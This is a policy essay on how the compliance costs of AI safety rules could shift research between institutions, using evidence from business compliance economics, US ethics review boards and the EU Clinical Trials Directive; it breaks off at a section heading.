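# How the compliance costs of AI safety rules would redistribute research across institutions

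## How a compliance cost can move research from one institution to another

AI safety rules are laws, regulations and official conditions that require people who build or study AI systems to take precautions, such as testing a model before releasing it, publishing a plan for handling severe risks, reporting accidents or applying for a licence. The European Union, California and New York have such rules for developers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Campaigners and some legislators want stricter ones. An organisation's compliance cost is the money, staff time and delay it bears because a rule applies to it.

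Compliance costs rarely fall evenly. A company with thousands of employees already has lawyers, security staff and people who deal with regulators, while in a university group of six, a professor does the paperwork in the evening. If a rule costs both about the same, the company barely notices, but the group may drop the project. Critics of AI regulation therefore argue that safety rules would hand frontier AI to established companies and drive out the academic and independent researchers who study AI risks. People made similar arguments about drug trials, medical devices and stem cells, which can now be checked against years of records. The argument is also incomplete, because a rule can exempt small institutions or create paid work for them.

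### Five kinds of cost

"Compliance cost" covers several burdens that work in different ways.

- A fixed cost stays about the same however much research an organisation does. Hiring a compliance officer, securing a building and writing a risk policy are examples.
- A per-project cost comes round again with each study, trial or model, as with an application form or a required safety test.
- Delay is time spent waiting for permission. A company can move its staff to other work in the meantime. A doctoral student on a three-year grant usually can't.
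- Uncertainty about what the regulator wants leads institutions to pay for legal advice, to do more than the rule requires, or to keep away from the subject.
- Loss of access means that researchers cannot get a pathogen, a cell line or an AI model at any price, because a rule forbids it or because whoever holds it has become nervous about sharing.

Simple arithmetic covers the fixed and per-project costs. Write F for the fixed cost, v for the cost per project, n for the number of projects and B for the organisation's budget. The burden, as a share of the budget, is then

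(F + v × n) / B

A hypothetical rule that imposes only a fixed cost of 1 million dollars would take 20% of the budget of a laboratory with 5 million dollars, but 0.2% of the budget of one with 500 million. Suppose the rule also cost 20,000 dollars per project, and the small laboratory ran 10 projects and the large one 1,000. This would take another 4% of each budget, for totals of 24% and 4.2%. The added share is the same for both because the number of projects is proportional to the budget. If the large organisation instead ran a few enormous projects, as a frontier AI developer does, per-project costs would also take a smaller share of its budget than of the small laboratory's.

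Five million dollars is a realistic budget for an academic research effort. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) examines computing research spending at 146 of the most research-intensive US universities. The median was $6.1 million in states that qualify for a federal programme to build up research capacity, and $14.9 million elsewhere. A fixed cost of $1 million would take about 16% of the lower median if it fell entirely on computing research.

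Legislators can change the result by setting F to zero for organisations below a certain size. This protects small organisations, but it also gives those just under the threshold a reason to stay there. The formula doesn't measure the other three kinds of cost, so it gives a burden of zero for a researcher who loses access to a model, even though the loss ends their project.

### What institutions do about it

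The obvious response to a compliance cost is to stop doing the research it applies to. This response is also among the hardest to observe, because nobody records the studies that researchers decided not to begin.

Other responses keep the research going but change who does it. Two institutions can merge and pay the fixed cost once. A small firm can do the early, cheap work and hand the late stages to a larger partner with a regulatory department, but it then loses control of the research. Allen and Taufer describe a similar pattern among universities. Leading a big computing project takes administrative staff and infrastructure that less wealthy universities are still building, so their researchers may find it easier to join as partners. Short deadlines make this worse. In March 2026 the US Department of Energy opened a $293 million AI-for-science programme with about six weeks to apply for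 the first phase, which suits institutions that already have teams in place. Allen and Taufer also worry that academics who need grants for promotion will study what is fundable instead of what they think matters most. They are writing about the cost of winning and administering grants, and they present much of this as a concern to investigate. But the cost of complying with a safety rule could similarly lead researchers to join a larger partner or change topic.

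Buying compliance from a specialist turns a fixed cost into something closer to a per-project cost. A consultancy that serves fifty laboratories can learn the rule once and charge each of them a fraction of the cost of learning it. This should help small institutions considerably, provided such specialists exist and charge prices a small laboratory can pay. They may not appear until years after a new rule is introduced.

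Researchers can also move abroad, though this is much easier for a theorist who needs only a laptop than for a team that needs a large data centre. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

Unlike the others, the last response brings an institution new income. If a law requires outside tests of AI models, a university spin-off or a non-profit that had no paying customers before may get paid to run them. The same rule can therefore raise costs for some safety researchers and income for others, and there is no way to know in advance which effect is larger.

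### Which firms pay the most

The formula predicts that small organisations bear the heaviest burden. The best general evidence, which comes from US businesses, only partly agrees.

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured compliance costs through wages. They rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, calculated the share of each occupation's time spent on regulatory tasks, and applied those shares to a government survey of about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance by their strictest measure, and 3.33% by a broad one that includes tax. Under the strictest measure, even compliance officers spend only 34.3% of their hours directly on regulatory tasks.

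The share that firms spend on compliance rises with size up to about 500 employees and then falls. Firms of around 500 spend a share 47% greater than the smallest firms do and 18% greater than the largest. These figures imply that the smallest firms' share is roughly a fifth lower than the largest firms'. Trebbi and Zhang kept both percentages in the version published in *The Review of Financial Studies*.

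Trebbi and colleagues found that firms with more than 500 employees save money by giving compliance work to dedicated specialists, as one would expect if compliance has fixed costs. Below 500 employees, exemptions explain much of the lower cost, because many US rules are lighter for small businesses or don't apply to them. The researchers also checked whether inspectors go easier on firms of certain sizes, and found no evidence that this contributes to the hump. The organisations to worry about may therefore be mid-sized ones, which are too big for the exemptions and too small to have a compliance department.

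It is unclear how far this applies to research. The study excludes educational institutions and does not separately measure the one-time cost of learning a rule and setting up systems to meet it, which would probably burden newcomers. It also omits outsourced compliance, though industry surveys it cites put outside advisers at only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. For the question of who leaves a field, the most serious gap is that the study covers only existing firms, so its averages exclude companies that a rule caused to close or kept from opening.

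In *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size*, Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards found that a 10% increase in the regulatory restrictions on an industry is associated with about 0.5% fewer small firms in it, and with no similar change in the number of large ones. This small association may not be causal. Their measure of regulation, a database that counts restrictive wording in federal rules, is also open to some doubt. When Trebbi and colleagues tested the database against known events, it showed regulation of oil and gas extraction increasing after a 2005 law that had loosened environmental rules for the industry.

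Both findings can be true, since exemptions may keep costs low for the small firms that survive, while a few others leave because they can't afford to comply. The economist Sam Peltzman gives two examples of rules that had real benefits but favoured larger firms, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). One is the requirement that drug companies prove new drugs safe and effective, which established firms can handle far better than small innovators. The other is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened banking rules after the financial crisis and led many smaller banks to leave the business.

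### Rules that incumbents might want

The advantage to large firms described so far is a side effect of the rules. According to an older and more cynical theory, rules are often made to create that advantage.

The best-known argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued that a powerful industry most wants the state to control the entry of new rivals. It prefers this even to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, whereas a barrier to entry keeps the gains with existing firms. Stigler cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

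Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a company would welcome a costly rule that applies to itself as well. Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. A rule raises everyone's costs, the small firms cut their output, and the price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost. Nobody has to go out of business for this to pay. In symbols, it is enough that

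ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ)) > ΔAC

Here ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, ΔMC is the increase in its rivals' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticities ε and εₛ measure how strongly buyers and rivals, respectively, respond to a change in price. If both elasticities are 1 and the dominant firm has half the market, the left side is a third of ΔMC, so the rule has to raise rivals' marginal cost by more than three times as much as it raises the dominant firm's average cost. If buyers will pay almost any price, so that ε is close to zero, the rule only has to raise rivals' marginal cost by more than it raises the dominant firm's average cost. Salop and Scheffman noted that, in the extreme case, a compulsory product standard can shut rivals out and cost the dominant firm virtually nothing.

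Much of what AI safety rules require, such as a written risk framework or an office that handles incident reports, looks like a fixed cost, which does not change the cost of one more unit. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional literature concentrated on variable costs. But fixed costs raise average costs, and if those rise enough, some small firms leave and others never enter, an effect Salop and Scheffman mention only in passing. This effect seems more relevant to AI than a rise in variable costs, although the firms that never enter are the hardest to count.

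There are good reasons not to accept Stigler's theory in full. A critique in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first weakness of his article, and Peltzman, who thinks the broader insight still holds, prefers a less absolute version. Stigler's own evidence includes a case where politics favoured small refineries. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8%. Government allocations often reflect the votes and sympathetic legislators that small firms have.

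Even so, the theory has been applied to AI. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* cites the policy analyst Adam Thierer for the view that AI incumbents often write the rules that govern them, and says these rules also protect them from competition. It offers no data, and it combines a claim about incumbents' motives with a claim about the rules' effects. A rule that every large company opposed can still help large companies, because F is the same for everyone. The record of US drug approval provides some evidence on whether lobbying explains the advantage of size.

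### How few organisations build frontier AI already

Frontier AI is in few hands now, and safety rules had very little to do with that.

By Stanford HAI's count, companies produced 87 of the 95 AI models from 2025 that the research group Epoch AI classed as notable. Academia produced one, collaborations between companies and universities produced five, and two came from elsewhere. OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Epoch AI's researchers choose the models by hand, for technical advances, historical importance or citations, so the list isn't a complete count, but companies' lead is clear. Stanford University and Tsinghua University are each credited with 26 notable models since 2014.

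The reason is mostly computing power. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called unequal access to it a main driver of the divide in AI research, and said that the divide had widened. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs, the chips that train AI models, for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The sample is small and the hardware has changed since. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million high-end Nvidia H100 GPUs at the end of 2025. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one is for a single person's experiment and the other is a company's total stock, but no adjustment would close a gap that large.

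Company spending is still climbing. In 2026, Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on data centres, chips and other capital investment, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, up to $88 billion. Together that is as much as $828 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). The first four companies together spent just over $200 billion in 2024 (Goldman, 2026, *Big tech hyperscalers will spend 700 billion on AI infrastructure this year*).

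Owning chips and training frontier models are separate businesses, and ownership is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also calculated that the five frontier developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, and their share is growing.

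The gap between universities is also widening. Stigler expected the leading US universities to lose ground in the long run because they had found no way to keep others from claiming federal research money. In computing, the leading departments have recently gained ground instead. In the most recent year of a survey that Allen and Taufer cite, research spending at the 90th percentile of doctoral computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles barely changed.

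OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. A fixed compliance cost of $1 million would be 0.002% of that computing budget alone, and a cost of $100 million would be 0.2%. A university could not train a frontier model even if it were completely exempt from the rule. If a safety rule reduces the number of organisations training frontier models, the ones that stop will therefore be those with budgets in between, namely smaller companies and non-profits such as the Allen Institute for AI, which also appears on the 2025 list.

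Academics do plenty of AI research without frontier budgets. Khandelwal and colleagues showed that four data-centre GPUs can train a language model with a billion parameters in 18 days, though one about seven times larger would take 170 days. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) based its conclusion on papers at leading language-technology conferences, whereas earlier work on foundation models had found that GPU resources and citations were correlated. Most of what the academics in the 2024 survey did cost less than training a large model from scratch. Between 70% and 80% used their GPUs for tasks such as adapting models, running them or training small ones, and 57% analysed how models work. Work on existing models requires access to them, so losing that access could easily matter more to academic safety research than any fee.

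### Two outcomes to test

The claim that safety rules would reshape AI research includes two predictions. The first is concentration of frontier work, in which a rule leaves fewer organisations training frontier models or increases the leaders' share of that work. The second is crowding out, in which one kind of institution loses research because a rule makes it too expensive or impossible to do there. This second prediction concerns academic safety work and independent safety research, meaning work on AI risks by people outside the company that developed the model.

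A rule could affect the number of frontier developers without affecting research at other institutions, and vice versa. A licence with a high fixed cost might stop another company from reaching the frontier without affecting universities. A liability rule that made developers wary of letting outsiders probe their models could greatly harm independent safety research without changing the number of frontier developers.

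Showing that a compliance cost moved research requires comparing who did which studies before and after the rule, preferably alongside a country or field that the rule did not cover. A hospital's bill for ethics review is evidence only that the review was expensive. In frontier AI, the comparison also has to account for the price of computing power, which was already pushing the work towards a few large companies before any of these laws took effect.

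## Institutional review boards and the cost of ethics review

US researchers who want to study people usually need an ethics board's permission. Leading medical schools and small hospitals must follow the same rule, and economists have measured what it costs them. Congress created the requirement in 1974 after the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service had followed hundreds of African American men since 1932, some with syphilis and some without. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the study's staff did not offer it to the men with syphilis until a press report revealed the mistreatment in 1972.

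An institutional review board (IRB) has at least five members, who check that a study keeps risks low, selects participants fairly and tells them enough to decide whether to take part. The researcher submits a protocol, or detailed plan, and the board can approve it, demand changes or reject it. According to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the amount of scrutiny depends on the risk. The board must meet to review a drug trial, or any study with more than minimal risk, and must review it again at least once a year. One experienced member can approve many low-risk studies alone, and some research, such as an anonymous survey, is exempt.

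Two sets of federal rules determine which studies need ethics review. The Common Rule covers research that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) or any of 19 other federal departments and agencies conducts or supports. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules for tests of the drugs, medical devices and other products it regulates, whoever funds them. A privately funded study of a new surgical technique may fall outside both sets of rules. Researchers would still find it hard to skip review, because most prominent medical journals require it, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants to reform the system.

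### Who pays for a review

Universities usually don't charge researchers with federal grants for a review by the university's own board. The university pays for the board out of indirect costs, the part of a grant that covers shared expenses such as buildings and administrators. Each university negotiates an indirect cost rate with the government, normally for four years at a time, and charges it on top of the direct costs of its federal grants.

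Since 1991 the government has capped the administrative part of this rate at 26% of direct costs, excluding certain items. COGR, an association of research universities, traces the cap to budget pressure and allegations of serious accounting errors. A university with $100 million of direct costs that count towards the cap and $30 million of administrative costs gets back at most $26 million, so if a new rule adds $1 million to its administrative costs, it pays all of it. A university with the same direct costs but only $20 million of administrative costs could recover the extra million, though perhaps not until it next negotiates its rate. Because some administrative costs are fixed, smaller universities should exceed the cap sooner.

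NEA's *Capped Costs, Increasing Pressures* (2025), a brief from the largest US teachers' union, attributes much of the growth in research costs to compliance and notes that universities often absorb what the government doesn't reimburse. The caps are higher for federal laboratories (33%) and industrial laboratories (36%).

In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, tried to reduce its payments for indirect costs by announcing a flat rate of 15%. The policy would have applied to universities' existing grants as well as new awards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Indirect Costs Policy for Research Grants* (2026). That rate would have covered both buildings and administration, but it is well below what the cap allows for administration alone.

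University associations have proposed a different model, called FAIR, which would treat regulatory compliance as a cost of the project that requires it, according to AIP (the American Institute of Physics). A new ethics rule would then increase what the government pays for a grant, whereas under the cap it leaves the university less money for everything else. AIP reported that in early 2026 Congress was considering spending bills whose accompanying reports would direct agencies to study FAIR but not to adopt it.

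### What a review costs

Much of the cost evidence comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital system. Wagner and Barnett (2000), in *Human Subjects Compliance Programs*, projected what a well-staffed board would cost there, using interviews with three experts, an earlier national survey of boards and the VA's own records. A hospital with 123 studies on people, the VA average, would pay $584,134 a year for 370 reviews. A hospital with 461 studies, the average of the ten busiest, would pay $1,009,760 for 1,383 reviews. The cost would equal 22.3% of research revenue at the average hospital but only 8.8% at the busier one.

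If costs rise linearly with the number of reviews, these two projections imply a fixed cost F of about $429,000 a year and a cost v of about $420 per review in the formula (F + v × n) / B. The fixed cost would equal 16.3% of the average hospital's research revenue but 3.7% of the busy one's, while the per-review costs would equal 5.9% and 5.1%. Nearly all of the busy hospital's advantage therefore comes from the fixed cost, because each hospital needs a director, a computer analyst and an administrative assistant however many studies it runs. The percentages probably overstate the burden relative to all research, since about 63% of VA studies had no dedicated funding that year but could still need reviews.

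Later studies surveyed real boards. *Economies of Scale in Institutional Review Boards* (Wagner and colleagues, 2004) collected costs from 81 boards at VA and VA-affiliated hospitals and used regression to relate cost to board size, measured by the number of reviews of any kind per year. A trade-press article, Relias Media's *Research tries to get a handle on IRB costs and variability*, reports the results.

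| Boards | Reviews a year | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|
| Wagner and Barnett, average VA hospital (projected) | 370 | $1,578 |
| Wagner and Barnett, busy VA hospital (projected) | 1,383 | $730 |
| Wagner and colleagues, small boards | up to 151 | $2,781 |
| Wagner and colleagues, medium-sized boards | up to 826 | $416 |
| Wagner and colleagues, large boards | more than 1,637 | $187 |

The projected costs are well above what the surveyed boards spent, perhaps because the projection assumes the staffing that experts recommended. In the survey, small boards paid almost fifteen times as much per review as large ones, with most of that gap lying between small and medium-sized boards. Large boards still spent $229 less per review than medium-sized ones, but that difference seems unlikely to decide whether a hospital runs a clinical trial.

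Of the 129 VA hospitals doing research on people in 1998, 43 had 20 or fewer studies and 23 had five or fewer. Wagner suggested that boards with fewer than about 100 reviews a year might do better to join a larger board nearby, giving up some control for service that might be faster and better.

Scale explains only part of the variation in cost per protocol. Byrne and colleagues (2006; also reported by Relias Media) found that higher-volume boards spent less per protocol on average, but that spending varied widely among boards of similar size. Paid staff spent a third as much time on protocols as board members did at some institutions, and twelve times as much at others. Byrne thought it unlikely that boards working in such different ways were all doing the job well. Some small institutions could perhaps cut their costs by reorganising the work, without merging.

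### Burdens on research and effects on where it happens

Silberman and Kahn (2011) searched for all the primary data on the costs of IRB review and found 52 studies. They defined costs broadly, to include time, money and limits on the scope of research, and counted a cost as burdensome only if it did nothing to protect participants. The studies documented delays to some projects, boards that asked for different and even competing changes to identical protocols, and some decisions that didn't match federal guidance. Silberman and Kahn concluded that the burden is real but that the evidence is too limited to estimate its size or to design reforms around. They made an exception for research at several hospitals at once, where review by each local board is likely to be burdensome.

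None of the studies reviewed here shows research moving from one institution to another because of ethics review. A delayed project can stay at the same hospital, and contradictory demands from a board waste researchers' time but don't necessarily send their study elsewhere. Wagner, Byrne and their colleagues measured the cost of boards that were operating, so hospitals that had given up research because of the cost don't appear in their results.

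According to IFP, HHS halted or limited federally funded studies at eight large research institutions, Duke and Johns Hopkins among them, from 1998 to 2002 because they had not followed proper IRB procedures. Federal inspectors concentrated on whether boards had documented each step, and universities responded by hiring full-time compliance staff. If compliance costs push small institutions out of research on people, their share of those studies should have fallen over the following years relative to their share of research that needs no ethics review, but the cost studies don't make this comparison.

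The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) comes closest to claiming that crowding out has happened. Its committee wrote that smaller and poorer institutions may lack the staff and expertise to comply with research regulations, which in some cases keeps them out of research they are well qualified to do. It added that some small and medium-sized institutions are so wary of breaking a rule that they decline research with even a slight risk. Both effects are plausible, but the committee did not count the cases and was discussing research regulation in general.

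Its figures on two other rules suggest that the advantage large universities have depends on the rule. Universities with more than $100 million a year in federal research funds estimated that disclosing foreign ties and other research security information cost them an average of $444,008 a year, against $100,202 for universities with less. For the NIH's policy on managing and sharing data, the estimates were nearly $1.4 million for the first group and just over $1 million for the second. The data policy is therefore much closer to a fixed cost, and takes a far larger share of a small university's budget than of a large one's.

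Researchers also spend time on compliance, which an IRB's accounts don't include. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of US universities and funding agencies that tries to reduce paperwork, surveys researchers with federal grants about how they spend their time. *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP* (Masucci, 2025) reports that researchers spent 42.3% of their research time on administrative requirements in the first two surveys and 44.3% in the 2018 survey, the latest listed. More than 11,000 researchers took part, according to *New Report Offers Roadmap for Reducing Regulatory Burdens on Research* (Licitra).

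These figures cover all the administrative requirements of grants, so they don't isolate the cost of ethics review. The load was heavier for researchers who studied people or animals, worked at public universities, or had funding from more than one agency. The survey leaves out researchers who have stopped applying for federal grants.

### Commercial boards

Small institutions can pay an independent board for a review instead of running their own. Independent boards, which have no connection to the organisations that conduct or sponsor research, have existed since 1968. In 1981 the FDA extended its review requirement to research outside institutions, including studies by doctors in private offices, and it later suggested that independent boards had multiplied in response. The rule thus encouraged a business that made compliance easier for outsiders, such as doctors with no university board,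 which is a useful precedent for a market in outside AI evaluators.

GAO found that independent boards reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, when they overtook university boards, which reviewed 42%. Researchers submit the underlying data voluntarily, and the pandemic may have distorted the figures for the last two years by halting much of the other work at universities and hospitals.

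Ownership of independent boards has become much more concentrated. GAO counted 31 organisations running them in April 2021, and estimated that 19 remained by the time it finished its review. Private equity firms had bought boards and merged them. Two companies, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the drug research that independent boards reviewed in 2021, or roughly 44% of all the drug research in GAO's data.

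This concentration is among reviewers, and there may be as many researchers as before. GAO attributes the growth of independent boards partly to drug companies, whose spending on clinical trials began to grow faster than federal funding in the 1980s. These companies wanted quick answers. Two independent boards told GAO that they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards at research institutions took about 18 weeks. Four boards are far too few to generalise from, but a survey of 263 government, hospital and university boards also found that university boards were slow, taking about 44 days on average to review studies that needed a full meeting.

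University boards have often reviewed academics' own studies and sent commercial studies to independent boards. Officials at one hospital told GAO that they may send later-stage clinical trials to independent boards and review other studies in-house. The review of a trial can therefore move to a company in another state while the doctors and patients stay where they are.

Academic hospitals can also create an outside board together. According to IFP, four medical centres in the New York area founded one, BRANY, in 1998 because their separate boards were often too slow and costly to attract industry trials. Sharing a board let them pay some of the fixed cost once and compete for research they had been at risk of losing.

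### One board for studies at many sites

Silberman and Kahn found good evidence of wasted effort in only one area, studies at several hospitals, and the government has since acted on it. The NIH announced in 2016 that it expected the multi-site studies it funds to use a single review board, and the policy took effect in 2018. In 2020, a revision of the Common Rule extended the requirement to most research that HHS supports at more than one US institution. The FDA, which had recommended single boards since 2006, proposed its own requirement in 2022.

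Federal officials had already removed one obstacle by making clear that a hospital would not be liable if an outside board broke the rules. The NIH also said in 2016 that a grant could pay a single board's fee as a direct cost. A university that is over its administrative cap therefore has a financial reason to use an outside board. Experts told GAO that independent boards are more likely to win this work because they generally have more experience with multi-site studies.

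INVESTED, an NIH-funded comparison of flu vaccines for people with serious heart conditions, was an early trial to use a central review board. Hospitals that accepted the central board's review got approval in 81 days on average, against 121 for the others, IFP reports. But they had higher costs and more administrative work at first because the process was new to them, and some repeated parts of the review locally. The National Academies found that reluctance to rely on a central board was more widespread, and reported that the workload of some boards had increased significantly. The savings from a single board therefore depend partly on whether other institutions trust its decisions.

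### Choice of board and quality of review

IFP wants to extend this option to all federally funded researchers by giving them the right to choose any qualified board. It also proposes that universities stop paying for boards out of indirect costs. Researchers would then see a price and could compare it with the speed and quality of the service. IFP compared the fees that 44 research universities charge industry sponsors with those of three independent boards. It found the fees similar, except that the independent boards charged more for the continuing reviews a long study needs.

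IFP's most striking example is a rare-disease study that used only stored samples, yet took two and a half years to get approved. An independent board told IFP that the study would almost certainly have been exempt, and that it would have charged $1,105 and taken about seven days. This case was extreme, and IFP's broader comparison of review times compares one VA medical centre between 2009 and 2011 with BRANY. The proposal could help researchers at small universities most, since they would get the same reviewers as everyone else. It could also take work away from university boards and raise their cost per review, though closing might be the better outcome for a very small board.

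Boards might compete by being lenient. Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that private equity owners' emphasis on profit or speed may have made boards less attentive to a study's potential harms. GAO reported in 2009 that one of three independent boards contacted by its undercover investigators had approved a protocol for testing a made-up medical device. IFP replies that all boards must follow the same federal rules and that a failed audit could put one out of business. But inspections seem too rare to pose much of a threat. There are about 2,300 boards, of which the FDA inspected an average of 133 a year between 2010 and 2021, and HHS aims for three or four routine inspections a year. IFP's proposal does include more inspections.

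University boards have conflicts of interest too. Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial in 1999 without having been told everything known about the risks. The lead researcher had a large financial stake in a company that stood to benefit, and the university depended on that company for research funding. A board independent of both the university and the company might have been stricter. The case supports independent review, and it also shows why researchers are subject to review at all. Critics respond that review makes patients wait longer for treatments. IFP cites an estimate that delays to one large heart attack trial published in 1988 led to several thousand deaths.

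Boards with lower costs per review aren't necessarily better. Byrne and colleagues found that members of high-volume boards spent about a third less time on each protocol than members of low-volume ones, perhaps because they were more practised or perhaps because they were rushing. The experts Wagner and Barnett interviewed thought very small boards could be worse as well as more expensive, because a board that sees fewer than 100 protocols a year never develops a routine. University boards also spend some of their extra time improving a study's design, which an independent board may not attempt.

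Neither the FDA nor HHS has assessed how well IRB reviews protect people, in part because nobody has a validated way to measure this. GAO recommended in 2023 that the agencies find one, and HHS agreed.

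## The European Clinical Trials Directive and academic drug trials

The studies of US ethics boards measured the cost of review but couldn't show whether it drove anyone out of research. Europe has better records on that question because its drug regulators counted applications to run drug trials before and after a major new law, the Clinical Trials Directive, and counted those from companies separately from those from universities and hospitals.

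The European Union adopted Directive 2001/20/EC, known as the Clinical Trials Directive, in 2001 and required member states to apply it from 1 May 2004. Germany did not do so until that August, and France and the Netherlands took about two years longer. The directive covered nearly all research in which people took a medicine, except studies that only observed patients using an approved drug in the approved way.

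EU guidance calls a sponsor commercial if its trial is part of a plan to get a drug approved for sale. Non-commercial sponsors are usually universities, hospitals and charities. They often ask questions that no company would pay to answer, such as whether patients do as well on fewer drugs or a shorter course of treatment. Companies sponsored about 60% of the EU's trials and other organisations about 40%, according to the European Commission's *Impact assessment report on the revision of the "Clinical Trials Directive" 2001/20/EC* (2012).

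### What the Directive required

Before enrolling anyone, researchers needed approval from an ethics committee and from the national drug regulator, each of which normally had up to 60 days to decide. They had to use drugs made to strict manufacturing standards, file a safety report every year and get permission for any substantial change to the trial. They also had to follow good clinical practice (GCP), a set of standards for running and documenting trials.

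In some countries these rules replaced very light ones. The German oncologist Wolfgang Berdel describes the old system in the opinion paper *Activation of Investigator-Initiated Clinical Trials with a Pharmaceutical for Cancer Patients* (2022). To start a small trial of a new cancer drug in 1981, Berdel sent the federal health office a letter and a folder of documents, attended a hearing of the university's ethics board, and began within a month.

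The Directive also required every trial to have a single sponsor with legal responsibility for all of it. This suited drug companies, which already had legal departments and contracts with the hospitals testing their products. Academic trials often depended on networks of doctors who agreed on a plan at a meeting and then treated their own patients. A university in one country often couldn't take legal responsibility for doctors in another.

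The sponsor had to arrange insurance or other compensation for injured participants. In many countries it also had to supply the drug for free. A company could give away its own product, but a university comparing two drugs already on the market might have to buy both. Hartmann and Hartmann-Vareilles (2006) point out in *The Clinical Trials Directive* that this was a particular problem in cancer and HIV research, where a trial may add a new medicine to several established ones.

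The Directive required a separate application for every trial in every country. In the United States, by contrast, a developer files one main dossier for an unapproved drug and adds each later trial as an amendment. The European Commission heard of a 280-site trial that required submitting 100,000 photocopied pages. A company could use what it learned about five national systems for its next drug, but a group of doctors might run only one multinational trial in a decade.

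These obligations hardly varied with risk. The European Commission describes a trial comparing two approved medicines, in which patients would have received one or the other anyway. Researchers assign the medicines at random and take a few extra blood pressure readings. Such a trial adds no risk to normal care, but its sponsor had nearly the same duties as a company giving a new compound to people for the first time. For approved drugs in their approved use, the Directive itself relaxed only the labelling rules and part of the application file.

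### Trial applications in six countries

Hartmann (2012), in *Impact assessment of the European Clinical Trials Directive*, collected figures for 2001 to 2009 from the six EU countries that authorised more than 500 drug trials a year. Hartmann compared the average number of applications in the three years before each country changed its law with the average in the three years after.

| Country | Non-commercial applications a year | Change | Commercial applications a year | Change |
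|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 592 to 256 | −57% | 656 to 576 | −12% |
| France | 310 to 247 | −20% | 885 to 727 | −18% |
| Spain | 130 to 104 | −20% | 446 to 556 | +25% |
| Netherlands | 292 to 246 | −16% | 405 to 351 | −13% |
| Germany | 197 to 259 | +31% | 1,300 to 1,170 | −10% |
| Italy | 153 to 260 | +70% | 433 to 479 | +11% |

The changes in the UK and France were statistically significant for both kinds of sponsor, as was the increase in Italian non-commercial applications. No other change in the table was statistically significant.

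In the UK, the non-commercial share of applications fell from 47% to 31%. This is much closer to evidence of crowding out than anything in the ethics review studies, because non-commercial institutions lost far more research than companies did in the same country and the same years. Commercial applications fell too, so companies didn't take over the missing trials. Over the whole period from 2001 to 2009, non-commercial applications fell by an average of 15.2% a year, while commercial ones were almost flat.

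In France and the Netherlands, by contrast, both kinds of research shrank by similar proportions, so the academic share barely changed. If the Directive was the cause, it reduced research there without redistributing it.

The figures count applications, and a trial needs a separate one in each country, so adding up the columns would count multinational trials several times. It would also exaggerate the role of companies, which accounted for 60% of EU trials but about 80% of applications. The UK figures leave out the earliest stage of testing, mostly in healthy volunteers, which needed no approval there before 2004.

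### Why academic trials grew in Italy

Italy had to follow the same Directive, but from 2003 it introduced measures to help academic researchers. It gave non-commercial sponsors their own legal status, waived their regulator and ethics committee fees, and provided for the cost of the drugs they tested. It also imposed a 5% levy on drug companies' promotional budgets to pay for independent research. Hartmann and Hartmann-Vareilles compared the laws of eight EU countries and found that only Italy and Belgium had special provisions for non-commercial trials. Other governments argued that patients deserved the same protection whoever ran the trial.

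The Italian figures show that a country could apply the Directive without losing academic trials, but it is harder to tell which measure was responsible. The waivers reduced compliance costs, while the levy gave academics new money for research, so a country that copied only the waivers might see a much smaller effect. Italy also had more room to grow, because it had fewer trials per person before 2004 than the other five countries.

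In July 2009, Italy set minimum requirements for the insurance of trial participants. Many institutions had to extend their existing policies or buy new ones, and they began to limit the number of trials their staff could start. Hartmann reports that the number of non-commercial trials fell that year after eight years of growth. One year's figure during a recession is weak evidence that the insurance rules caused the drop, but the mechanism is plausible because fee waivers don't help a hospital that can't get the insurance it needs.

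### What compliance cost

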